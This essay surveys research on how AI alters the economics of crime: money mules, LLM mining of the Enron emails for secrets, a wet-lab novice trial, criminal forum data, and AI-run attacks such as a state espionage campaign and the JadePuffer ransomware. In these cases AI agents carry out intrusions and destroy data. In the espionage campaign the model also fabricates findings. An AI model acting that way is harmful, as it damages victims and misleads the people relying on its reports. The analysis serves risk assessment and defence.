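Thieves get around bank reversals by using *money mules*, who receive stolen money in their own accounts and forward it in a form the bank cannot take back. Many mules think they have found a real job. In Florêncio and Herley's example, a thief moves $9,000 from a victim to a mule, who keeps $900 as commission and forwards $8,100. When the fraud is discovered, the bank refunds the victim and takes the $9,000 back from the mule. The thief has in effect stolen $8,100 from the mule. If the mule can't repay the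 money, a bank bears the loss.

A mule is useful for only one or two transfers before the bank catches on, so thieves constantly need new ones. Florêncio and Herley cite a 2010 estimate by the technology company Cisco that there could be as many as 10,000 stolen credentials for every one the available mules could handle. They also cite a single network of infected computers that collected 8,310 bank passwords in ten days. At one transfer per mule, using a year's worth of those passwords would take about 300,000 mules. Roughly, then,

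$$\text{accounts emptied} = \min(\text{accounts broken into},\ \text{transfers the mules can carry}).$$

As long as money mules are scarcer than stolen passwords, stealing more or fewer passwords would not change the amount of fraud. An AI system that doubled the supply of stolen passwords would mostly add passwords that nobody can use.

The low price of stolen passwords fits this explanation. Florêncio and Herley report credentials for accounts holding $10 million on offer for $500, which makes no sense if the accounts are easy to empty. But these are asking prices on forums full of cheats, as they acknowledge, and nobody had observed a sale. A comparison in their *Phishing and Money Mules* (2010) is more convincing. In 2007, 40% of phishing sites imitated PayPal, which handled $12 billion in payments that year. The four largest American investment firms together attracted less than 1%,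 although one of them, Fidelity, managed $1.3 trillion. PayPal even offered customers a stronger login than Fidelity did. The most likely reason for the difference is that PayPal exists to send money to strangers, whereas money seldom leaves a Fidelity savings account.

This limit has since loosened. It never fully protected small businesses, which Regulation E does not cover. Cryptocurrency later gave criminals a way to collect payments that no bank can reverse. A fraudster can also persuade victims to send the money themselves, so the bank has no stolen password to detect. Investment fraud, which accounts for billions of dollars in reported losses, commonly works this way. Herley wrote in 2014 that the pool of money in cybercrime seemed much smaller than people often assumed. That may have been right about stolen passwords, but it would be a poor guide to online fraud today.

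### Attacks that are both broad and tailored

Until recently, attackers had to choose between many victims and much effort on each. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, argue that large language models, the systems behind AI chatbots, could remove the choice. They use a simple formula:

$$\text{value} = (\text{profit per victim} \times \text{number of victims}) - \text{cost of finding and developing the attack}.$$

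Developing an attack costs a lot before it earns anything, so attackers pick popular software and treat all its users alike. Ransomware attackers, for example, lock a victim's files and demand payment to release them, because nearly everyone wants their files back. Many victims would probably pay more to protect something else on the computer, but the attacker would have to read through everything to find it.

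A customer's leaked password for an online shop may also open her email. A thief might still ignore the inbox, partly because an ordinary inbox is hard to turn into money. But a language model could read all of it and pick out whatever she would least like others to see.

Carlini and colleagues tested this on half a million emails to and from 150 employees of Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001. A conventional search tool found just over 300 passwords, and just under 70% of the items it flagged were correct. A language model found over 600, with more than 95% correct. The conventional tool cost $1.50 to run, and the cheapest language models cost $60 to $100. When the researchers translated a sample of the emails into Arabic, Bengali and Mandarin, the conventional tool's count dropped to 21 passwords, while the language model's varied by about 6% across all the languages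 tested.

They then gave a more capable model each employee's emails and asked it to describe the people that employee wrote to. The model correctly worked out from clues scattered over many messages that one man was having an affair with a colleague. No keyword search would have found that. Running this model on all the emails would have cost several thousand dollars.

The result is striking but limited. The Enron emails have been public for over twenty years, so the model's training data may include them or articles about them. People also send fewer passwords by email now than they did in 2001. Although the test shows that a model can find a secret, it doesn't show that the man would have paid to keep it.

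Carlini and colleagues also gave a model the code of 200 browser extensions with fewer than 1,000 users each. The model reported flaws in 54, and the researchers confirmed 19 of these, three of them serious. The run cost $270, or $90 for each serious flaw, which they judged too expensive to be worthwhile for an attacker. They had to check every report themselves because the models of early 2025 could not do it. Models have since become much better at this, as the surge in newly registered flaws suggests.

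These experiments bear on Herley's argument that variety protects targets. Twenty small groups are safer than one large group because each needs its own attack, but that protection disappears if a single model can adapt to all twenty. A model might also improve selection by judging from people's messages how likely they are to pay. Its general knowledge of people might let it learn from fewer past victims. Nobody seems to have measured how accurate such judgements would be. This would be one of the more useful things to measure, because better ranking helped the attacker in the worked example more than a tenfold price cut did.

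Carlini and colleagues expect attackers to tolerate the models' mistakes, because if 10% of attempts fail after a model reports a flaw that doesn't exist, the attacker loses only 10% of the value. That holds when failed attempts take little time or money. In their own test, about two-thirds of the reports were wrong, and a person had to check each one.

### What falling prices change

The prices in those experiments are already out of date. In *The plunging price of thought*, a report from the research group Epoch AI, Emberson and Roodman (2026) estimate that the cost of reaching a given score on AI tests has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, give the example of a science exam on which an AI model could score 75% for about 30 cents a question in January 2025. Less than 18 months later,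 another model did as well for 0.04 cents a question. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates a slower fall of five to ten times a year, and cites other estimates ranging from about threefold to a thousandfold depending on the task.

Carlini and colleagues published their results in May 2025. Over the 19 months to December 2026, a fivefold yearly fall would make the same work about 13 times cheaper, and a 13-fold yearly fall would make it about 58 times cheaper. If we take "several thousand dollars" as $3,000, the estimates are:

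| Task | Cost in 2025 | Estimated cost in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Searching the Enron emails for passwords | $60 to $100 | $1 to $8 |
| Finding personal secrets in the same emails | about $3,000 | $50 to $240 |
| Checking 200 browser extensions for flaws | $270 | $5 to $21 |

These are extrapolations from price trends that come mainly from exam questions and games. Most of the expense here is for reading large amounts of text, which may have become cheaper at a different rate. There is some evidence from the task itself, though. Carlini and colleagues found that a small 2024 model spotted passwords in the Enron emails better than the original 2023 GPT-4, at less than a hundredth of the price.

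On these estimates, a language model now costs roughly as much as the conventional tool did, or a few times more. Searching one employee's emails for secrets would have cost about $20 in 2025 and would now cost between 35 cents and $1.60. The price of reading the emails is therefore no longer much of an obstacle, but attackers still have to get into the account and then get paid.

Those remaining costs limit what an attacker gains from cheaper AI. If AI accounted for the whole $10 cost of a failed attempt in the worked example, a 13-fold yearly fall in its price would take the attacker from 51 victims to 358 in about eleven months, and to 818 in less than two years. But if $2 of the $10 paid for something AI can't do, such as handling payments, the attacker would find only about 228 victims even if AI became free. Forecasting how cheaper AI will affect a particular crime therefore requires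 a breakdown of the offender's costs, and published figures on that are scarce.

Defenders can use the same cheap AI as attackers. Garg and Dev (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and the New Economics of Cyberattacks*, predicted that AI would lower the cost of attacks and raise the gains from them, but would also narrow the gap between attackers and defenders, because whichever side was behind would benefit more. They had no data to test this. Herley's model suggests that defenders could use AI to run decoys that look like promising victims and waste the attacker's time. Running decoys by hand takes as much patience as running the scam, but an AI system could keep up thousands of such conversations, which would make real victims a smaller share of the replies. But if scammers automate their side of the conversation too, they lose very little from each wasted hour.

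### Offenders who do not want money

All of this applies only to attackers who want money. Carlini and colleagues set aside spies, activists and people who attack out of curiosity, and Herley also separates financial from non-financial attacks. Attackers spent several hours getting into the journalist Mat Honan's accounts and then wiped his devices. Honan thought he was lucky that they had not gone on to his bank, but Herley argues that they would almost certainly have made no money from it.

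He is probably right, but the attackers had already done serious damage without a mule or a buyer. For an offender who wants to destroy something, $G$ is whatever the destruction is worth to them, and they don't have to turn the attack into money. Florêncio and Herley even suggest that criminals' shift from hacking for sport to hacking for money was good news, because it directed them at banks, which have centuries of experience with fraud. How reassuring their argument is therefore depends on how many capable people want something other than money.

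## Who commits harm, and whether AI has enlarged the group

The need to make a profit does little to restrain people who attack out of conviction or spite, or because a government employs them to. They are dangerous when they also have the means, but few people have both the motive and the means. AI could enlarge that group by supplying some of the means.

### Four things a serious offender needs

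Scratching a parked car takes only the inclination. Extorting a large company also takes the skill to get in, the persistence to continue through weeks of failed attempts, and often accomplices who will help and keep quiet. The number of people who have everything they need is

$$\text{offenders} = N \times p_{\text{inclined}} \times p_{\text{skilled}} \times p_{\text{persistent}} \times p_{\text{helped}},$$

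where $N$ is the population and each share counts only the people left by the one before it. So $p_{\text{skilled}}$ is the share of inclined people who have the skill, which may be very different from the share of everyone who has it.

Each of the traits needed to commit harm is uncommon, so very few people have all of them, and the traits also tend to exclude each other. People learn chemistry or network security over years of study and employment, which also give them an income, colleagues who know them and a lot to lose. Insiders with a grudge are the exception, because their job gave them both the skill and a target.

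Suppose that one in 10,000 of ten million adults is inclined to commit some serious harm. One in 50 of those has the skill, one in ten of the skilled would persist, and half of the persistent can find the help they need. That leaves one offender. If AI then raises the number with enough skill from 20 to 200, the outcome depends heavily on the other traits:

| | Inclined | Skilled enough | Persistent | Have the help they need |
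|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 1,000 | 20 | 2 | 1 |
| AI supplies skill, and newcomers are as persistent as the rest | 1,000 | 200 | 20 | 10 |
| AI supplies skill, but newcomers are a fifth as persistent | 1,000 | 200 | 5.6 | 2.8 |
| AI also does the tedious work, so half persist and nobody needs accomplices | 1,000 | 200 | 100 | 100 |

For an AI system that only gives advice, the third row seems more realistic than the second, because people who never made the effort to learn a skill are probably less persistent than people who did. An agent that carries out the work itself could bring the result closer to the last row, which has a hundred times as many offenders as the first even though nobody has become more inclined to do harm. A test that measures only skill can't show which row applies.

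### Offenders who need no profit

Herley's profit condition still formally applies to these offenders, but they weigh gains and losses differently from a thief. Someone taking revenge on a former employer already has a target and doesn't have to identify viable victims in a large population. They may spend months on an attack that no thief would think worth an afternoon. A person who attacks for a cause may count one success as worth a hundred failures, and if they don't mind being caught, the risk of arrest does little to deter them.

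State attackers are paid whether or not the attack works, and their employer gives them training, colleagues and time. A government can therefore hire people who together have the necessary traits, while a lone offender has to possess or find all of them. States hold back mostly for policy reasons, such as fear of retaliation or a preference for stealing secrets over sabotage.

These offenders also choose specific targets, which limits how many people they threaten. A man with a grievance against one company is a serious danger to that company but almost no danger to anyone else. The exception is an offender who wants to kill as many people as possible and doesn't much care who they are.

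### Why mass-casualty attackers are few and often inept

After the attacks of September 2001, American leaders expected terrorists to turn to chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Bergen (2026) recounts in the counterterrorism journal *CTC Sentinel* that Vice President Dick Cheney travelled with a full biohazard suit. Several senior politicians and scholars predicted a mass-casualty attack with such weapons within five or ten years (*A review of the question of WMD terrorism*, 2019), but none occurred in that time.

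Bergen suggests that officials who knew the history would have been more sceptical, and he points to Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with tens of thousands of followers. The cult had money, trained scientists and years to prepare, but its attempts to kill with biological agents failed. Its 1995 nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway injured thousands and killed 13 people, far fewer than a group with those resources might have killed.

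The anthrax letters of autumn 2001 killed five people. The review describes the sender as an extremely highly trained researcher at the leading American biodefence laboratory. The FBI reached the same conclusion, though its suspect died before any trial. If that is right, the skill came from inside the laboratory, where most people who want to kill strangers could not get it.

Militant groups also find it hard to learn. According to research quoted in Schneier on Security's *How Smart are Islamic Terrorists?*, many conspiracies divide their members into cells for secrecy, so what one cell learns does not reach the others. In undivided groups, the people who prepare an attack usually carry it out too, and the group loses their experience. Even the relatively successful Madrid bombers of 2004 were so careless that investigators quickly pieced the plot together. Al-Qaeda's weapons research had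 the same problem. An American intelligence officer told Hoffman (2014), in *Low-Tech Terrorism*, that it consisted of several separate projects, with different scientists in different places.

This evidence is biased because researchers learn most about the plots that investigators uncovered, which may be the clumsier ones. The hijackers of September 2001 were competent enough to kill nearly 3,000 people without any of the exotic weapons that officials later feared. Hoffman argues that guns and bombs remain the greater danger. Exotic attacks may therefore be rare partly because people who want to kill have simpler methods available. And because such attacks are so rare, a decade without one is weak evidence about how likely they are.

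AI could plausibly help with the learning problem. A chatbot can answer questions at any hour and, unlike a person, can't be arrested after the first attempt. But we need tests to find out whether its answers make an untrained person competent at physical work.

### What AI did for novices in a laboratory

By early 2025, test results suggested that language models could give expert-level help with virology. METR (2026), a research group that evaluates AI systems, notes that OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that access to language models raised novices' accuracy on biology tasks done at a computer from about 5% to over 17%.

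*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested the physical part in a randomised trial. The 153 participants had minimal laboratory experience and worked alone for 39 four-hour sessions in the summer of 2025. Their tasks modelled the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a virus not known to cause disease. All participants could use the internet, and about half could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety classifiers.

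Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence of tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The people with AI did better at growing cells, where 69% succeeded compared with 55%, a difference just short of statistical significance. They also got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues afterwards pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

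Very few participants finished, which weakens the main result. The researchers had planned for completion rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The trial is therefore good evidence against a very large effect in 2025 but poor evidence against a moderate one. Moderate effects can accumulate. If AI independently made each of three steps 1.42 times as likely to succeed, it would make completing all three $1.42^3 \approx 2.9$ times as likely. That is slightly above the range the trial supports for the whole sequence (0.24 to 2.62), and the steps are not independent, because someone who is good at one tends to be good at the next.

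The models often gave the novices wrong DNA sequences and reagents, and Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may lack the knowledge to recognise a wrong answer or ask a useful follow-up question. Those who used AI more did no better at growing cells. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, presumably because videos show how to do the physical work.

The trial tested participants' skill and removed nearly every other obstacle. Participants were paid by the hour, received a bonus for completing the protocol, worked in a fully equipped laboratory and had no need for secrecy. Even so, 25 of the 153 dropped out or missed too many sessions. Real offenders would have to find the materials and a laboratory, keep everything secret and continue without pay, so many more of them would probably give up.

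The main reason not to apply the result to the present is the age of the models. Most date from the first half of 2025, and GPT-5 was available only for the last two weeks of the trial. Models have since improved a great deal, and people have had more practice using them. Hong and colleagues also warn against treating the trial as an estimate of the worst case.

Forecasters had expected AI to help more. Experts and "superforecasters", people with strong records in predicting events, had guessed completion rates of 12% without AI and 27% with it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that they thought a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a future trial found a fivefold effect on novices' success. The smaller increase in risk makes sense if most of the newly capable would still lack the inclination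 or persistence to cause an outbreak.

### What criminals tell each other about AI

Cybercrime leaves a much larger record than terrorism because many offenders discuss their work on open forums. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) uses CrimeBB, a University of Cambridge collection of more than 100 million posts from over 15 years of forums and chat channels. The team searched it for AI terms and kept 97,895 threads that began between November 2022, the month of ChatGPT's release, and December 2025. Two researchers analysed 3,203 of these closely, and one also read more than 20,000 further discussions.

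The researchers compared their findings with two scenarios. In the "Stand-Alone Complex", a phrase from Japanese science fiction, one person can buy and run a set of AI agents that does the work of a crime gang. In "vibercrime", chatbots that write code help beginners enter cybercrime and skilled programmers work somewhat faster, but the way cybercrime makes money stays much the same. The forums showed some signs of each scenario, in a much less dramatic form than either name suggests.

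Beginners gained little. They already had ready-made scripts, which other members sold or gave away, and a chatbot's code was not much use to someone who couldn't tell which part of it had broken. Chatbots marketed to criminals attracted many requests for free access but almost no reports of success. In 2024 the apparent developers of one such product complained about press coverage of the product, which they called "nothing more than an unrestricted ChatGPT". Hughes and colleagues also found that ways to get around the restrictions on mainstream models had become scarce by late 2024 and usually worked for only a few days or a week.

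People who could already program gained the most, but in ordinary ways. They spent less time looking up error messages and more time checking what the model had written. The threads up to December 2025 contained no credible account of anyone using a language model to find a new software flaw.

Bot accounts and fraud changed more than hacking did. Forum members used language models to fill websites built only to collect advertising money, to make automated social media accounts look human, and to keep up conversations in romance scams. These schemes earn little per attempt, so they depended on automation long before ChatGPT. Many members complained that their income was falling anyway, as competitors automated too and victims grew warier. One bet that if 5,000 people on the forum copied the idea of AI-generated influencers, 4,995 would fail.

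There was also little discussion of AI-assisted coding or hacking. A language model sorted the threads by theme and linked only 2,603 of them, or 2.7%, to that topic, and about a fifth of those were irrelevant. It also labelled 106 threads as describing a barrier that AI had helped someone overcome, but the researchers found the detailed labels almost always wrong and did not rely on them.

Hughes and colleagues later extended the data to 10 July 2026. From January, AI-assisted coding spread quickly on the forums, at about the same time as in ordinary software companies. Beginners still complained they couldn't get anything useful out of it. Others announced they had finished a program with AI's help, then found they couldn't make money from it. The conference version of *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* ended by suggesting that even talk of "vibercriminals" might overstate the disruption.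 The extended version omits that remark but still finds no evidence of major structural change in hacking.

The paper's explanation is its most convincing part. Since the 2000s, criminals have been able to buy most technical work as a service, so a shortage of technical skill no longer limited the growth of ordinary cybercrime. Cheap scripts had already done for beginners much of what AI was supposed to do. AI should therefore enlarge the group of offenders most where skill is still scarce and nobody sells a substitute, as in intrusions into well-defended organisations.

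### Attacks in which AI did much of the work

Reports of individual attacks are more alarming. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes a criminal with limited technical skills who used an AI coding agent in 2025 to steal data from 17 organisations within a month. The criminal demanded ransoms of up to $500,000. Jackson and colleagues conclude that the complexity of an attack is now a weak indicator of the attacker's skill.

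State employees were doing the same against better-defended targets. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a September 2025 operation that the company attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. Anthropic's model Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the most important steps. Claude also exaggerated findings and sometimes fabricated them, so the operators had to check its results.

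In May 2026, Google announced that it had, for the first time, found an attacker with a zero-day exploit that it believes was developed with AI's help. The attacker was a criminal who planned to use the exploit widely. The Next Web's *Google found the first AI-generated zero-day exploit* says that Google stopped the attack before it started, but Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* says only that its discovery "may have prevented" the attack. The case is important evidence of what criminals can now do, but it adds nothing measurable to the count of harm.

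The best candidate for a newcomer to the group is the person behind JadePuffer, a ransomware attack that the security company Sysdig reported in July 2026. *JADEPUFFER* (Paganini, 2026) relays Sysdig's account of an AI agent that broke into a server, encrypted a database and destroyed data without a person operating it. A person had still chosen the victim, set up the infrastructure and supplied stolen credentials, according to AInauten's *The ‘first’ AI-run ransomware attack still needed a human*. In Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier*, a Sysdig specialist said that someone with no ransomware skills could potentially do the same.

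The operator made basic mistakes. In *The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)*, Scholes (2026) reports that Aaron Walton, an analyst at the security company Expel, thought the work looked distinctly unskilled. Nobody had kept the keys needed to unlock the victim's data, so paying could not have brought it back. Walton also told Axios that the AI may have made up the payment address. The attack was hopeless as a business, but it still destroyed the victim's data. If AI enables more people like this to carry out attacks, the need to make a profit will prevent less harm, because incompetent extortionists can cause damage before they discover that they can't collect.

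Later cases involve more experienced people. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) argues that sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers. Yet its two most detailed hacking cases concern suspected Russian state espionage and suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, an established criminal collective. One affiliate broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customer organisations, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. Very few people caused a great deal of harm, but they were probably already offenders.

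### Why the forums and the case reports disagree

Forum data could lag behind what criminals can do. People who have found a profitable method have good reason to keep it secret, and CrimeBB does not cover closed groups or large criminal organisations. The software that sorted threads by topic could also miss new topics, because it set aside any thread without enough similar threads to form a group. On six boards devoted to AI, it set aside 44% of threads. The data stop in July 2026, just as the reports about JadePuffer came out.

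Hughes and colleagues answer that a useful technique seldom stays secret for long, because someone starts selling it or selling lessons in it. Their data support this, since the forums contained plenty of talk about bots and fake images, where AI had made a difference. Because members discussed these uses openly, their silence about AI-run hacking is stronger evidence that it is rare. But the two sides also disagree about what is on the forums. Walton told Axios that members regularly compare models and share strategies for writing prompts, while Hughes and colleagues found very little of that apart from attempts to get round restrictions. They may have been looking at different forums.

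The case reports come mainly from companies that sell AI or security. Hughes and colleagues point out that these companies have an incentive to present small experiments as a major trend. Anthropic says its September cases are not typical misuse. The reports are also less independent than they look. Jackson and colleagues took their 2025 extortion case from Anthropic, so the two accounts count as one piece of evidence. They write that the attacker gave instructions and then "watched" the system work, but Anthropic wrote in its November report that people were still very much directing those earlier operations.

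*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) has the broadest data from any company. It covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026, and gives each a risk score that combines the threat from the user, the model's contribution and the likely damage. The share of accounts with medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of that year to 56% in the second. More users of low and moderate skill were asking for help with live attacks, not just with preparation. A user's technical skill correlated at only 0.28 with the rest of the score, accounting for about 8% of the variation.

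Guru and colleagues' study of people who misuse AI makes skill look less important than it is, so it is weak evidence against the finding that skilled people gain most. They chose accounts with enough malicious activity to analyse in detail, which would usually exclude a beginner who tried and failed. Claude also graded each user's skill from their requests, and a beginner with a capable assistant may look more expert than they are. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise in risk. A share of banned accounts also cannot show how common such attacks are among all users, or how many people made them.

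Both bodies of evidence can be right, because they describe different people. The forums show what the typical small-time offender gets out of AI, which up to mid-2026 was not much. The companies' files show the most successful misuse, and a few beginners who succeed would appear there without changing the average on any forum. The forums are the better source for estimating how many offenders there are, but they are a poor guide to total damage if a small number of attacks cause most of it.

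### More offenders, or more harm from each

Total harm depends on more than the size of the group:

$$\text{harm} = \text{offenders} \times \text{attempts by each} \times \text{success rate} \times \text{damage per success}.$$

Suppose 100 offenders each attack ten organisations a year and succeed 10% of the time, which makes 100 break-ins. If AI lets each of them attack 50 organisations a year, there will be 300 break-ins with no new offenders, even if the success rate drops to 6%. Now suppose that AI instead brings in 200 beginners, who each attack ten organisations a year and succeed 2% of the time. The number of offenders triples, but break-ins rise only from 100 to 140.

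So far, there is stronger evidence that AI has increased the harm each offender does than that it has increased the number of offenders. The Chinese group and the ShinyHunters affiliates were already inclined to do harm before they used AI, and agents did work that would otherwise have needed a larger team. Even the 2025 extortionist, who may well have been new to attacks of that kind, stands out mainly for reaching 17 organisations in a month. The evidence for a larger group consists of a few cases like that one and JadePuffer, and the shift that Guru and colleagues saw among less skilled users. This shows that newcomers exist, but nobody has counted them. Agents that do harm unasked would increase total harm without increasing the number of offenders.

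The right response depends on whether the growth comes from established groups or from beginners. If a few established groups are doing more, each arrest or banned account prevents more harm than it used to. If the growth comes from beginners, police will be looking for people with no record and no known associates, and arresting or banning any one of them will prevent little harm.

AI might also enlarge the group by making more people inclined to offend. Hughes and colleagues suggest that job losses could prove to be AI's most important effect on cybercrime, if programmers who can't find legitimate work turn to fraud. Forum members were complaining in 2025 that freelance programming had dried up, which is evidence of anxiety but doesn't show that anyone has turned to fraud. Any who did would bring their technical skill with them, and skilled forum members got the most out of AI.

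## Which protections weaken when attacks become cheap

Whether AI brings in new offenders or lets established ones attack more often, they all face the same protections. Some protections are accidental, such as the tedium of reading a stranger's emails, and others are deliberate, such as a bank's power to reverse a transfer. We can assess both kinds by asking what they require from the offender and whether AI can supply it.

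AI can supply the text, code and patient attention that an attack needs, but it can't hold a passport or go to prison. If a customer's shop password also opens her email, a thief who has it may need to spend hours reading several thousand messages to find something useful. A language model can now do that reading for about a dollar. If the email company also asks for a code from her phone, the thief has to get the phone, which AI can't supply, or trick her into giving the code away, which AI can help with.

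The test applies only to protections that make an attack harder but still possible. Once a programmer has properly fixed a flaw, attacks that rely on it will fail no matter how much effort goes into them.

| Protection | What it costs the offender | Can AI pay? | Basis for the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill | Years of learning, or an expert's fee | Increasingly | Tests and reported attacks, though beginners on forums gained little up to mid-2026 |
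| Labour per target | Hours of reading and writing | Mostly | Interviews with scam workers and a small experiment |
| Fluent language | A fluent speaker's time | Yes | The same interviews, and a search test in several languages |
| Obscurity of small targets | Work that one small target can't repay | Mostly | Price estimates |
| Accomplices who may refuse or report | Wages, trust and the risk of betrayal | For desk work | Experiments on cheating, otherwise argument |
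| Physical access | Travel and exposure | No, though it may help to hire someone | Argument, with some support from the 2025 laboratory trial |
| Reversible payments | A money mule, or a victim who pays willingly | Only by persuading people | Bank rules and older data |
| Verified identity | A real person's papers, or good forgeries | In part | One price range for bought identities |
| Liability of a traceable person | The risk of punishment | No | Argument, and one estimate of how few offenders police catch |

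### Skill, labour, language and obscurity

Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that language models found under 20% of the flaws in CyberGym, an academic test, at the start of 2025 and over 85% in 2026. But small-time offenders on the forums saw little benefit up to July 2026, partly because a beginner can't tell which part of a program has broken. The ability to judge whether work is any good, which the person behind JadePuffer apparently lacked, may therefore be the last part of skill to lose its protective value.

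The best evidence on labour comes from romance-baiting, a fraud in which scammers spend weeks befriending or courting someone online and then steer them into a fake investment. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan et al., 2025) draws on interviews with 145 insiders from scam compounds in Southeast Asia, most of them survivors of trafficking. In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of the staff worked only on finding victims and winning their trust by text message. Senior staff stepped in to take the money. The compounds already used language models widely.

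Gressel and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 22 people chatted for a week with a person and a language model, believing both were human. They trusted the model more and complied with 46% of its requests, compared with 18% of the person's. The difference is large, but the sample was small, and the experiment tested whether a model could win trust, not whether anyone would hand over their savings.

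Cheaper labour may also change who becomes a victim. The scam workers ask early on about a person's job, city and investment experience, and the team drops anyone who looks poor or hard to persuade, because building each relationship takes so many hours. If software builds the relationships, the team has much less reason to drop these people, and someone with modest savings may become worth pursuing.

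People used to be safer from scams if few scammers could write their language convincingly. The compounds' technical teams now build translation tools on language models, and the model that searched the Enron emails for passwords did about as well in Bengali as in English. If this protection is gone, fraud should be rising fastest in countries whose languages few scammers speak. Comparing national crime surveys would be a good way to check.

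Small targets were safe because the return was too small to justify the work of attacking them. Finding serious flaws in little-used browser extensions cost Carlini and colleagues $90 per flaw, and would now cost between $2 and $7 if prices for this work have followed the general trend. AI does not make an obscure target more valuable, though, since an extension with 500 users still gives an attacker access to only 500 people.

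### Accomplices who may refuse or report

Anyone who helps with a crime can refuse, ask for more money or go to the police. The scam compounds try to prevent this with debt, threats and violence, but 145 insiders still talked to researchers.

Suppose each of the 300 people in the Myanmar division has a 1% chance of informing on it in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of them does is

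$$1 - 0.99^{300} \approx 95\%.$$

If software replaces the 87% who chat with victims, 39 people remain, and the chance that at least one of them talks falls to $1 - 0.99^{39} \approx 32\%$. The 1% is invented, and the real drop could be larger, because managers who share in the profits are probably less likely to talk than captives. Gressel and colleagues add that language models don't need a large building that police could raid.

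Software may also be more likely to follow unethical instructions than the people it replaces. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments in which people delegated a task to a human or a machine and could ask it to cheat. The machines were far more likely than the humans to carry out fully unethical instructions. Explicit prohibitions written for the particular task reduced this but usually did not eliminate it. The gap may be smaller for real crimes such as fraud, which are much more serious than cheating in an experiment and which developers train models harder to refuse.

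Some parts of a crime still require someone to be physically present. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), a legal paper, argues that AI agents could soon hire people for those parts and tell each of them only what they need to know. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (2025) suggests that automatic payment could attract helpers who don't know that an AI system is paying them. Both papers argue from what is technically possible, which is weak evidence of how often it will happen. People can't refuse to take part in a crime they don't recognise, but they also have no reason to keep it secret and will probably tell the police everything they know if asked.

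Accomplices matter even more in a seizure of power. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) points out that a traditional coup needs many conspirators, while a small group with highly advanced AI might manage without them. This forecast concerns systems that outperform the best human experts at tasks such as persuasion and military command. Soldiers have ended coups by refusing orders, and that protection would disappear if a group could seize power without them.

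### Protections that AI cannot easily buy off

To get past the other four protections, offenders need something AI can't easily supply. This makes the protections durable but not necessarily strong, and some were patchy long before AI.

Physical access is the simplest case. A burglar has to be at the house, and someone who wants to make a virus has to handle laboratory equipment. The novices in the 2025 laboratory trial found that difficult with or without AI. An agent could hire someone for the physical work, but then the offender again depends on an accomplice.

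A bank's power to reverse a payment doesn't depend on how the thief got into the account, so better ways of breaking in don't weaken it. But it protects only money that moves through banks. Gressel and colleagues cite estimates that criminals laundered more than $75 billion in stolen cryptocurrency through scam-linked accounts in four years.

Identity checks add a cost to every account an offender opens. Scam workers often buy identities for their dating and social media profiles, at $70 to $100 each. If a platform closes such an account after 100 approaches, the identity alone costs at least 70 cents per approach, however cheap AI becomes. If the platform closes it only after 10,000, the cost falls to about a cent. An identity check therefore protects people mainly when the platform also closes bad accounts quickly. AI may lower the price of identities by forging documents or faces. Scam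 compounds already sometimes use deepfakes in video calls, so remote checks will probably weaken before in-person ones.

Liability deters only people whom the police can find. According to Gressel and colleagues, police catch fewer than 0.05% of romance-baiting offenders. At that rate, if everyone caught served five years, the average offender would spend less than one day in prison. The threat is much more serious for an employee who has access to the company's accounts and would be an obvious suspect. AI might help that employee hide what they did, but the employee would still face prison if convicted.

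### Guardians with too much to do

A guardian can also fail because there are too many cases to handle. A software maintainer, a content moderator or a bank fraud clerk may be able to stop an attack but not get to it in time.

This is happening to curl, a free data-transfer tool that many other programs use. Stenberg (2025), in *From suspicion to published curl CVE*, wrote that its seven-person security team received three or four reports a week and that somebody usually replied within an hour. In October 2026, the team received about ten reports a day over several days, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*. That is about 20 times the earlier rate, and at that pace curl would receive as many reports in two months as in the first six years of its reporting programme.

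The curl maintainers responded by giving up some protection. Since 26 October they have required people to report flaws of low or medium severity in public, so that more volunteers can help. Stenberg (2026) explains in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* that over 90% of recent reports fell below high severity. He accepts that the change gives attackers slightly longer to exploit a flaw before users have the fix, but he sees no way to avoid this. No attacker had to defeat the maintainers for this protection to weaken, and most of the people who overloaded them were presumably trying to help.

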